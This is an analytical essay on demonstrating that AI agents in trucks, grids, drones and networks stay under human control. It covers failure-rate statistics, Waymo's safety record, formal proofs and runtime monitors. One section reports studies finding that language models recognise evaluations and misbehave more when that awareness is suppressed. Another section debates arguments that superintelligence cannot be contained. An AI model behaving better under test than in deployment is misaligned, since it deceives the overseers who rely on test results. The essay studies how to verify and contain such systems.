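Nobody set these figures with AI agents in mind, so an assessor has to choose a rate that fits the harm. An assessor can tolerate a logistics agent ignoring a correction and sending blankets to the wrong depot more often than a drone attacking after a recall order. The rate should also take account of the size of the fleet. If a navy has 200 uncrewed vessels that each spend 5,000 hours a year at sea, the fleet operates for a million hours a year. The navy would then lose control of a vessel about ten times a year at a rate of 10^-5 per hour, or about once in ten years at 10^-7.

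For equipment that acts only in an emergency, IEC 61508 instead uses the probability that it fails when needed. This measure suits a stop command. Testers need 299 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that a stop command works at least 99% of the time. A few drills can expose a faulty stop mechanism, but they can't show that a mechanism is dependable.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has a constant hazard rate λ. Its chance of running for T hours without a failure is exp(−λT). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

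exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/T, fewer than one test in twenty would run for T hours without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three and call 3/T the 95% upper bound. The bound is the highest rate that a sceptic could still reasonably believe, not an estimate of the true rate, which may be much lower.

To get the bound below 10^-5 per hour, a system needs 300,000 failure-free hours. One system would take 34 years to accumulate those hours, but 100 copies running at once would take 125 days. The table applies the same rule to stricter rates.

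| Benchmark | Rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One system | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 level 1, upper limit | 10^-5 | 300,000 | 34 years | 125 days |
| IEC 61508 level 2, upper limit | 10^-6 | 3 million | 342 years | 3.4 years |
| US road deaths, at 25 mph | 2.7 × 10^-7 | 11 million | 1,255 years | 12.5 years |
| IEC 61508 level 3, upper limit | 10^-7 | 30 million | 3,420 years | 34 years |
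| IEC 61508 level 4, upper limit | 10^-8 | 300 million | 34,200 years | 342 years |
| Catastrophic failure in aviation | 10^-9 | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |

One failure in T hours raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 3/T to about 4.7/T, so the level 1 test grows from 300,000 hours to about 474,000. Testers who call the failure a fluke, fix its cause and keep the earlier hours are counting hours from a different version of the system.

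### The limits of testing, from aircraft to cars

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software that must have a failure probability of 10^-7 to 10^-9 on missions of one to ten hours. The strictest case, 10^-9 over ten hours, means an average of ten billion hours between failures. One system would run for about 1.1 million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would still take about 114 years to produce one failure.

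Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways round the problem. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the rate at which testers find and fix faults, but this still requires an impractical amount of testing. Fault tolerance relies on several teams writing separate versions of the software, so that one version can take over when another fails. If two versions each have a 10^-5 chance of failing in any hour, and they fail independently, both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But Butler and Finelli found that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at such low rates. The same applies when one AI agent supervises another, because both may misread the same unusual situation if developers trained them on similar data.

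Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from probability theory. They observed that developers don't usually supply a rigorous demonstration for software in the most critical roles, where requirements are often near or beyond the state of the art. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that requirements of less than 10^-9 failures per hour had prompted the 1993 work.

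The argument reached a wider public through *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report in which Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer would take about 11 billion miles, because deaths are rare and a small difference is hard to tell from chance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence before the cars go on sale.

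Regulators have sometimes approved systems without this kind of proof. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, who headed avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority, as admitting that the authority could not fully verify the Airbus A320's software, although it had certified the aircraft. The authority relied on evidence about how engineers had designed and checked the software. Decades of airline service suggest that this can work for software whose engineers specified what every part should do. The A320 is a weaker precedent for a language-model agent, because developers can't trace most of the agent's behaviour to a written requirement.

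Safety specialists also disagree about whether to state such low rates at all. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, and highly recommends it for validation at level 4, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out. Ladkin (2005) advises engineers to stop claiming ultra-low failure rates that they can't demonstrate. That is good advice for anyone offering an AI agent for a dangerous role, because a claim of 10^-5 supported by evidence, combined with limits on the harm each failure can do, is better than an unsupported claim of 10^-9.

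### Predicting the next six months

If a system has run for six months without a loss of control, an operator often wants to know how likely it is to get through the next six. This is a more practical question than what the hazard rate might be.

Bayesian statistics can answer this, given a starting belief about the hazard rate. Suppose the assessor starts with a flat prior, which treats every possible rate as equally plausible. After t0 failure-free hours, high rates have become implausible, and the assessor's belief about λ follows the density t0 × exp(−λt0). The chance of surviving another t hours is the average of exp(−λt) over that belief:

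P(survive t more hours) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−λt) × t0 × exp(−λt0) dλ = t0/(t0 + t).

After six months without a failure, the chance of another six is only one in two. The assessor can be 90% confident of roughly 20 more days without one, a ninth of the past period, and 99% confident of less than two days. To be 90% confident of a year without failure, the operator would first need nine such years.

The answer depends on the prior. A flat prior gives a lot of weight to very high failure rates. Another common prior, which weights each rate by 1/√λ, raises the estimated chance of six more failure-free months from 50% to 71%. The assessor could then be 90% confident about the next 43 days. Neither this period nor the one from the flat prior is long enough for someone planning to leave a system in a substation for five years. Both calculations also assume a constant hazard, so a system that degrades during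 the next six months would do worse than either prediction.

### What prior evidence can save

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have inspected its design, tested an earlier version, or seen a mathematical proof that the software can't exceed a certain limit. Bayesian methods let them include this evidence, but the result can depend heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

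Conservative Bayesian methods reduce this problem. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for instance 90% confidence that the hazard rate is no more than 10^-6 per hour. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior that fits the statement. If θ is the initial confidence that the rate is at most ε, and the claim to demonstrate is that the rate is at most a higher value p, then after T failure-free hours the confidence in the claim is at least

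θ × exp(−εT) / [θ × exp(−εT) + (1 − θ) × exp(−pT)].

This prior places all the doubt just above p, where the claim would be false but the system would be most likely to pass the test. The table shows how many failure-free hours are needed for 95% confidence that the rate is at most 10^-5, when ε is 10^-6.

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 10^-6 | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
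| 50% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

Strong prior evidence can shorten the test by more than two-thirds, but starting with 50% confidence makes it no shorter than the rule of three requires. In the last row, someone who begins with 95% confidence needs no test at all, so an assessor should examine the reasons for that confidence at least as closely as the test results.

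An initial confidence of 90% may be reasonable for a protective relay with a fixed rule. It would be hard to defend for a general agent, given the Australian Signals Directorate's doubts about whether anyone can validate such systems reliably. Evidence from an older version helps only if the new one is no worse, and a developer can easily be wrong about that. The evidence behind the initial confidence must also be separate from the test, or the assessor will count the same hours twice.

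Testers can also count smaller failures, which happen more often. If one in a thousand ignored corrections leads to serious harm, testers can divide the rate of ignored corrections by a thousand to estimate the rate of serious harm before any occurs. This makes testing much quicker, but it assumes that the ratio stays the same in conditions the test left out, such as war and storms.

### Why copies do not replace long runs

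A thousand copies can collect hours a thousand times as fast as one system, but they can't show how any of them would behave later in a run. Suppose the hazard rises so that the cumulative hazard after t hours is

H(t) = (t/1000)^2.

A tester runs 1,000 copies for ten hours each. Each copy has a cumulative hazard of 0.0001, which adds up to 0.1 across the test, so the tester has a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If so, the rule of three turns the 10,000 failure-free hours into an upper bound of 0.0003 failures per hour. A constant rate within that bound would give a 1,000-hour run at most a 26% chance of failure, but the true chance is 63%.

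The tester could have spent the same 10,000 hours on ten runs of 1,000 hours. The chance that all ten would finish without a failure is less than 0.005%, so this test would almost certainly have exposed the problem. The calculation from the short runs was correct, but it wrongly assumed a constant failure rate. More ten-hour runs would have made the tester more confident without making the estimate more accurate.

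Testers can avoid assuming a constant hazard by counting complete runs. If n full-length runs all finish without a loss of control, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure per run is about 3/n, however the hazard changes during a run. For a 14-day role in which no more than one run in 100 may fail, testers need 299 successful runs of 14 days, or about 100,000 hours. A hundred copies could do this in three rounds lasting 42 days in total. Copies do help here, because each one runs for as long as it would have to in service.

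This method provides no evidence about day 15, so extending the role from two weeks to three requires new tests. It also treats the first run and the fiftieth alike, although worn sensors or changing tactics may make later runs more dangerous.

### Which hours count

Operators sometimes offer a large total of failure-free hours without saying where the hours came from. Strigini drew attention to what such totals assume in a message of December 2025, which Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes. He defended the RAND conclusion while noting that the calculation assumes an unchanged system that people use in an unchanged way. An hour of operation should count towards a claim about a particular system only under the following conditions:

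- The same version was running, with the same model, tools, permissions and standing instructions.
- The operating conditions matched the intended ones, including the weather, the workload, the people supervising and any enemy interference.
- Someone would have noticed a loss of control if one had occurred.
- The copies were independent, so that one copy's success was not simply a repeat of another's.
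- The system did not behave better because it was under test.

Missed failures can make a record look far better than it is. The operator of an Australian government portal could have logged 2,016 failure-free hours in the 84 days between an OpenAI agent's access to the portal and OpenAI's warning. If staff would notice only a fraction d of failures, then after T hours with none recorded, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/(dT) instead of 3/T. Testers can estimate d through unannounced drills, because they know how many faults they introduced.

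Independence is harder to check. If 100 trucks drive the same dry road in the same week, they have not had 100 separate chances to meet ice. Software agents may also read the same faulty data or pass messages to one another, as OpenAI's agents did through a shared software store. Testers should vary the scenarios between copies of the system and report both the total hours and the number of different situations the copies met.

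The condition about behaviour under test is the most unusual, because a truck's brakes work the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and records of conversations and agent runs. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92. The models recognised tests more easily in agent runs than in chats. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model wrote that it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit.

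These models are old, and the 13% excludes any cases where the model recognised the test without saying so. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it. But when Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of test awareness, it misbehaved more often in some settings, so an assessor can't assume that test awareness has no effect. Testing on copies of real deployments can reduce the effect.

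Several modest problems can together greatly reduce the number of hours that count. Suppose an operator reports 300,000 failure-free hours, which would meet the level 1 limit. Only 40% came from the current version, which leaves 120,000. Drills suggest that staff notice three-quarters of failures, which reduces the useful total to 90,000. If the agent recognises a third of its tests and always behaves well in them, 60,000 hours remain. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 5 × 10^-5 per hour, five times what the operator claimed.

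### Replacing models before the hours are complete

Developers replace AI models much faster than a single system can collect this evidence. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 in May and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. A system that always used the newest of either developer's models listed here would have changed models every one to four months, while one copy needs 34 years to show that it meets even the level 1 limit.

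Suppose a developer releases a model every four months and sets aside the first 30 days for testing. Each copy can then run for 720 hours of testing.

| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours | Copies running for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 per hour | 300,000 | 417 |
| 10^-6 per hour | 3 million | 4,167 |
| 10^-7 per hour | 30 million | 41,667 |
| 10^-9 per hour | 3 billion | About 4.2 million |

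A large company could run 417 software agents for a month. An army would find it much harder to run 417 vehicles day and night with crews on hand to check them, and impractical to run 41,667. A month-long test would also miss any failure that first appears on day 40.

An operator can accumulate failure-free hours without losing evidence to updates by keeping one version for years, but it also keeps that version's known faults and may lose the developer's support. The problem is worse for armed forces, since a drone that never changes gives the enemy time to learn its weaknesses. They could lose less evidence with each update by keeping the stop and recall functions separate from the parts they update most often. Hours on an unchanged recall function could still count if engineers can show that the updates don't affect it.

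### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's robotaxis probably have the strongest public safety record of any autonomous system that works among ordinary people. Waymo says they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes per million miles with an estimate for human drivers in the same places.

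| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's method deals with several common mistakes in comparing its cars with human drivers. The human crash rates come from police reports and mileage records for the counties where Waymo operates, and cover only passenger vehicles on the same types of road. Researchers give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because a busy city centre has more crashes than a quiet suburb. They count every crash, regardless of who caused it. For crashes with any injury, they raise the human rate because people don't report 32% of them to the police. They make no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably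 favours the human drivers.

The result for serious crashes is robust. Based on Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance, while its cars had three. With three crashes, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about 7.75 divided by the distance, or 0.03 per million miles, which is still only about a seventh of the human rate.

Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, so it counts them together with serious injuries. Its total of 271.3 million miles is very close to the 275 million in the RAND calculation, but that figure applies only if nobody died. The national death rate that RAND used also includes motorways and rural roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city streets.

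An independent study supports the general finding, though not the size of every difference. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS, a research body that US insurers fund, found 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and Waymo's rate in Austin was 4% higher, though the sample there was small. Waymo's own data show a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, but they cover a longer period and a different type of crash, so the two figures don't directly conflict.

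IIHS also had to remove hundreds of duplicate records before it could compare anything, and it judged that only 22% of 736 crashes were serious enough for a person to report. Other robotaxi companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. IIHS concluded that the federal data system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. An assessor of weapons or grid controllers would start from a much worse position, because there may be no public reports at all.

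ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* objects to the human benchmark because the average human-driven car may be old and lack modern safety equipment. Waymo responded with a study, done with the insurer Swiss Re, that covered 25 million miles and compared its cars with human-driven ones from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than these newer cars. The objection is fair, but the age and equipment of human-driven cars don't seem to explain most of the difference. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, whom ArenaEV also cites, thinks the mileage is enough for a direct comparison with human drivers.

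The human mileage data also can't separate day driving from night driving, and none of the cities has much snow. Waymo called its results "unequivocal" in September 2026, but it acknowledges in its description of the method that no perfect comparison is available. The cars achieved their record with advice from remote staff, so it would not carry over to a fleet that had fewer staff or lost contact with them.

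### What the Waymo record leaves out

Waymo combines the miles from all its software and hardware versions, since dividing them would leave too few for each. It relies on separate checks before release to decide whether a new version is safe. Combining the miles is reasonable for measuring robotaxis' effect on road safety, but the total can't show that the version on the road today has the same low rate.

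The size of the fleet partly makes up for this. Waymo (2026) reported in March that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. To show that a new version has fewer serious crashes than human drivers, the fleet must drive about 14 million miles without one, which takes less than four weeks. The RAND test for deaths would take well over a year, and by then Waymo would probably have changed the software again. It is therefore much easier to gather evidence about failures that people have fairly often.

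The miles also come from a limited set of conditions. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have had repeated trouble with roadworks. The company stopped freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, after at least 13 had driven into closed freeway zones, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*. Its cars returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On November 5, three of them entered an active construction zone south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic.

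California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11 after incidents in construction zones. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" and noted that the incidents had followed corrective action for similar ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service across the United States. The company says that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, a count of crashes would not have included them.

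The ban is consistent with the crash record. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that federal data show a falling crash rate per mile, even though accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew. A system can become safer on average and still have a dangerous fault in one situation. An assessor who looked only at the average would approve the system for freeways as well as city streets.

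Several faults affected the whole fleet at once. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after an empty robotaxi drove into a flooded road in April 2026. Regulators estimated that all of them had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Running the same software in thousands of cars gives many chances to find a fault, but that fault can affect every car. If a storm floods a whole city, all the cars there may make the same mistake at around the same time. A single enemy deception could likewise cause the same mistake throughout an armed fleet with a common fault.

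Fixes can fail across a fleet too. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that federal investigators are now asking whether the update worked, because most of the violations came after it. An assessor who started with high confidence in the repaired version would have been wrong and would have asked for too few new miles.

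Another recall concerned a robotaxi's response to a police officer. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the officer signalled the car to stop at an intersection in May 2026, and it did. Traffic then hid the officer from its sensors, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. It should have kept following the instruction after it lost sight of the officer. Waymo's safety comparison would count the collision if it met one of the crash definitions, but it doesn't include the rate at which Waymo's cars fail to follow police instructions. An assessor would need that rate, and the number of instructions the cars received, to judge whether people can control them.

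## Proving limits on behaviour instead of testing for them

A proof can cover cases that tests never reach. If engineers prove that a vehicle never crosses a boundary, the result holds on day 14 as well as on day 1, without hundreds of thousands of hours of failure-free testing. The proof depends on assumptions about the brakes, the sensors and the ground, but engineers can usually test those much faster than the whole system.

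A sound theorem is central to some researchers' argument that reliably containing the most capable AI systems is mathematically impossible, but the theorem proves much less than that.

### The argument from the halting problem

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used this result to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person. A journal published the paper in 2021. The argument runs as follows:

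1. Containing an AI means blocking whatever would harm people and allowing the rest, which requires a procedure that can tell the two apart.
2. Suppose such a procedure exists and is right about every program and every input.
3. Take any program that may or may not stop. Write a new program that runs the first one in isolation and, if it stops, carries out a harmful act.
4. The new program does harm exactly when the original one stops, so the harm checker would also reveal whether the original stops.
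5. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program, so no perfect harm checker exists.
6. A superintelligence could run any program at all, and its input would include the state of the world. Therefore nobody can contain it.

Steps 2 to 5 validly prove that no checker is right about every program. The weak points are steps 1 and 6. Step 1 requires the checker to allow everything harmless, but a cautious checker could block whatever it can't show to be harmless. It would stop some useful work but let no harm through. Step 6 moves from a claim about all programs to a claim about one machine. No general method can decide which programs stop, but anyone can see that a program that only adds two numbers will stop.

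Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification, meaning mathematical proof about software, works for restricted programs and has helped make train scheduling safe, but they argue that such restrictions are incompatible with a machine meant to solve epidemics or poverty. That may be true of a superintelligence, but software that drives a truck or sets a voltage doesn't need to be able to run any program on any input.

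Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues more broadly that none of four types of control over an AI offers both complete control and complete safety. He illustrates them with a self-driving car's possible responses to "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym. Explicit control fails when someone gives the order "Disobey!", which the machine can obey only by disobeying. Delegated control leaves the AI in charge. Implicit and aligned control trade some control for some safety without guaranteeing either.

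The "Disobey!" paradox shows that no machine can obey every possible sentence, but operators don't need one that does. Orders to stop, slow down or return involve no paradox, and implicit control is close to what an assessor should want from a truck. Yampolskiy also concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and concedes that people can verify and fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses. The systems now entering logistics, infrastructure and weapons lie between the two, so his argument doesn't settle whether people can control them. A commentary in Scientific American nevertheless treats his 2022 paper as showing that the control problem has no solution.

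His point about time is stronger. In a 2024 remark quoted in *designing for perpetual control*, he compares AI safety to perpetual motion, because software that keeps rewriting itself would need a "perpetual safety device" to keep each new version as safe as the last. The preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) presents this as a theorem that no algorithm can tell, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the next change. According to the preprint, people can still verify one fixed system at one moment.

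An assessor should treat a proof as expired whenever the part of the system it covers changes. Operators can also refuse any change to that part unless it comes with a new proof. Agents that save notes and reread them are a harder case, because their behaviour can change while their code stays the same. A proof about such an agent has to hold whatever the notes contain.

### Systems that engineers design for checking

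In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the halting argument but point out that it concerns an arbitrary AI. Engineers can instead start from components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties.

One example is a neural network that always makes a fixed number of calculations and then stops. Engineers could in principle check it by trying every input, but an input of only 100 bits has about 10^30 possible values. A computer that tried a billion a second would need 40 trillion years. Adding a filter that checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default takes much less work. The filter guarantees that no unacceptable output gets through, whatever the network does, provided that someone can define "unacceptable".

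Agents make this harder because they call a language model in a loop that may never end, whereas a single answer ends after a limited number of steps. A filter that approves each answer separately may also miss the harm the answers do together. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the loop into a final state, effectively setting a hard limit on run length.

If a run is limited to a fixed number of steps, a computer could in principle answer any question about what happens during it. However, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that a checker that is always right must use almost that many steps on some programs. Checking a 14-day run could therefore take about as much computing as the run itself.

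Pérez-Acle also gives an example of a program that no finite test can prove safe. It looks for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. Mathematicians have suspected since the 18th century that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. The program passed tests of up to a million steps.

Ordinary programs rarely contain a hidden violation like this. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% broke the safety rule, and a 128-step test caught every violation he could confirm. These programs had at most 24 instructions, so the results are weak evidence about AI agents. An opponent who knows how a checker works can write a program that defeats any shortcut the checker takes, which is a serious concern for weapons and military networks.

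Verifiers used in practice avoid the problem by rejecting any program they cannot prove safe, even though some of those programs are safe. The eBPF verifier in the Linux operating system, for instance, applies this rule to extensions.

Engineers can also enforce a rule without analysing the agent. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) points out that no analysis can decide for every program whether an agent "stays within its refund limit". A payment system can still refuse refunds above the limit. This works if the agent has no other way to pay and the system adds up all the agent's refunds, so that it can't split a large refund into many small ones.

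### What researchers proved about ACAS Xu

The best-known proofs about neural networks concern ACAS Xu, a system that helps uncrewed aircraft avoid collisions. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, examined 45 networks from an early prototype, each with 300 artificial neurons. The networks take in the speed and course of the aircraft and any nearby intruder, and advise whether to turn. They proved, for example, that a network always reports no conflict when the intruder is far enough away, and never when it is close and on a collision course.

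Reluplex searches for a counterexample. It combines the network's equations with the opposite of the desired property and looks for an input that satisfies them all. If there is none, the property holds for every input in the range. The search is hard because each neuron computes max(0, x), so it either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. With 300 neurons, there are up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Reluplex splits a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. This made it possible to verify these networks, while earlier tools could handle only 10 to 20 neurons in a single hidden layer.

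*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the work can still grow exponentially with the size of the network. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Large language models, with billions of adjustable numbers, are far larger than any network in the ACAS Xu studies. Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to state precisely the property to be proved. "Far enough away" can be defined as a number of metres, but there is no such formula for "misleads the operator".

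The 2017 proofs also covered single pieces of advice, not whole encounters. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the prototype networks together with the movement of the aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors and an intruder that flew straight, and still found encounters that ended in a collision. The earlier proofs remained correct, but they did not show that the system avoided collisions. An assessor should therefore ask whether engineers have proved the property the role depends on or only an easier one.

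### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate deals with movement over time. It is a function B of the system's state that meets three conditions:

- B is zero or less in every state where the system may start.
- B is above zero in every unsafe state.
- B can't rise above zero as the system moves.

A system that starts safely can then never reach an unsafe state, and nobody has to simulate every possible path.

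Suppose a truck is travelling at speed v towards a wall at distance d, and its brakes slow it at a constant rate b. Let

B = v²/(2b) − d,

which is the distance the truck needs to stop minus the distance it has. B would be positive if the truck went through the wall, because d would be negative. During braking, v falls at rate b and d falls at rate v, so

dB/dt = (v/b) × (−b) + v = 0.

B therefore stays constant. If B was zero or less when braking began, the truck stops in time. A few lines of algebra prove this for every speed and distance, which no number of test drives could do.

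Engineers can easily find a suitable function B for a truck moving in a straight line. For a power grid with thousands of interacting parts, they may fail to find one even if the grid is safe.

### A runtime-assurance example

Runtime assurance uses this kind of proof to limit a controller that nobody can verify. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes an arrangement in which an unverified controller proposes a command, and a trusted filter either passes it on or replaces it with a safe one.

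Consider a supply vehicle that must not enter a minefield:

1. **The complex controller** is an AI planner that chooses the vehicle's speed and direction. Engineers prove nothing about it.
2. **The monitor** is a small program that reads the vehicle's speed v and its distance d from the edge of the minefield ten times a second.
3. **The switching rule** takes control away from the planner when d is no more than the distance the vehicle might need to stop.
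4. **The verified backup** applies the brakes. The barrier certificate above shows that it stops the vehicle in time if it starts early enough.
5. **The time margin** allows for the delay before the brakes take hold.

The monitor switches to the backup when

d ≤ vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b) + e.

Here τ is the longest possible delay, a is the greatest acceleration the planner could command during it, b is the weakest braking, and e is the largest error in the distance reading. The first two terms give the distance the vehicle covers during the delay, and the third gives the distance it needs to brake.

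Suppose the vehicle is moving at 10 metres per second. The delay is at most 0.5 seconds, made up of 0.1 until the next reading, 0.1 for the monitor to act and 0.3 for the brakes to take hold. The planner can accelerate at 2 m/s², the brakes slow the vehicle at 4 m/s², and the distance reading may be wrong by up to 2 metres. In the worst case, the vehicle travels 5.25 metres during the delay, reaches 11 metres per second and needs another 15.1 metres to stop. Allowing for sensor error, the monitor has to switch 22.4 metres from the minefield. A rule based only on the braking distance at the current speed would switch at a reading of 12.5 metres, and the vehicle could stop almost 10 metres inside the minefield.

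Engineers also need to test the assumptions. If mud halves the vehicle's deceleration to 2 m/s², it could stop about 15 metres inside the minefield even if it follows the correct rule. Engineers should therefore measure braking on the worst ground the vehicle will meet and use that figure.

The switch can be more gradual. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts the Simplex approach, which hands control to a backup, with filters that change a command only as much as safety requires. On the supply vehicle, a filter could gradually lower the permitted speed as the minefield gets closer. Both designs depend on the vehicle being safe when it stands still, which it may not be under enemy fire.

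Runtime assurance is especially useful for long runs because the limit doesn't depend on how the planner behaves. If the planner loses its instructions or drifts from its goal, the vehicle still stays out of the minefield on day 14. Developers can replace the planner without losing the proof, provided the new one can't bypass the monitor or make the vehicle accelerate faster than the engineers assumed. The monitor can also enforce a stop order by starting the backup as soon as the order arrives. But it won't react if the planner takes ammunition to the wrong unit by a safe route.

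### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to provide guarantees for much more capable systems. Their proposal has three parts:

- **The world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what people are unsure about.
- **The safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
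- **The verifier** produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that applies if the world model is right.

The verifier can check what the AI proposes to do without anyone having to understand the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't give enough confidence. They note that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

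One objection is that the world may be too complex to model accurately. The paper replies that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. It also argues that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, that would show that people can build accurate models. This last argument is reasonable for a deliberate takeover but weak for accidents, because a grid controller can cause a blackout without predicting anything well.

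Errors in the model matter more over long runs. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps guarantees safety with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. An agent that takes one step per second takes about 1.2 million steps in 14 days. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety over that period is only about 30%. To reach 99%, ε would have to be below about one in 120 million. The paper suggests approving the system for a limited period, watching for signs that the model is wrong, and having a trusted backup ready. These measures are sensible, but they bring back the need for testing, because the monitoring has to be shown to work.

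Harm is also hard to specify. An AI may keep a simple proxy for harm low, such as the number of reported injuries, while causing harm that the proxy misses. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that other safety methods also require people to define what they want, that AI could help to draft and criticise specifications, and that engineers can often define safety for a whole vehicle even when they can't define it for the part that recognises objects. The last reply is the most useful for an assessor because it focuses on outcomes that people can measure.

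Producing the proofs may be the easiest part to improve. The paper expected AI to take over much of this specialised work, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover wrote machine-checked proofs for five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Competition problems are exactly defined, but someone still has to write a correct world model and specification for a port or a battlefield.

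Dalrymple and colleagues note that narrower guarantees, such as limits on where hardware can operate and remote kill switches, may be feasible even if their most ambitious ideas fail. Logistics, infrastructure and weapons also need these narrower guarantees first.

### What proof can cover in each role

| Role | Limits that suit proof | Main assumptions | What proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
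| Freight truck | Speed and stopping distance | Brakes, sensors and road surface | Whether it follows a police officer's signals |
| Grid controller | Voltage and current | An accurate model of the grid | Which district should lose power first |
| Armed drone | Area, flight time and number of shots | Navigation that works despite jamming | Whether a person is a combatant |
| Network agent | Permitted commands and machines | No way round the access controls | Whether an alert is a real attack |
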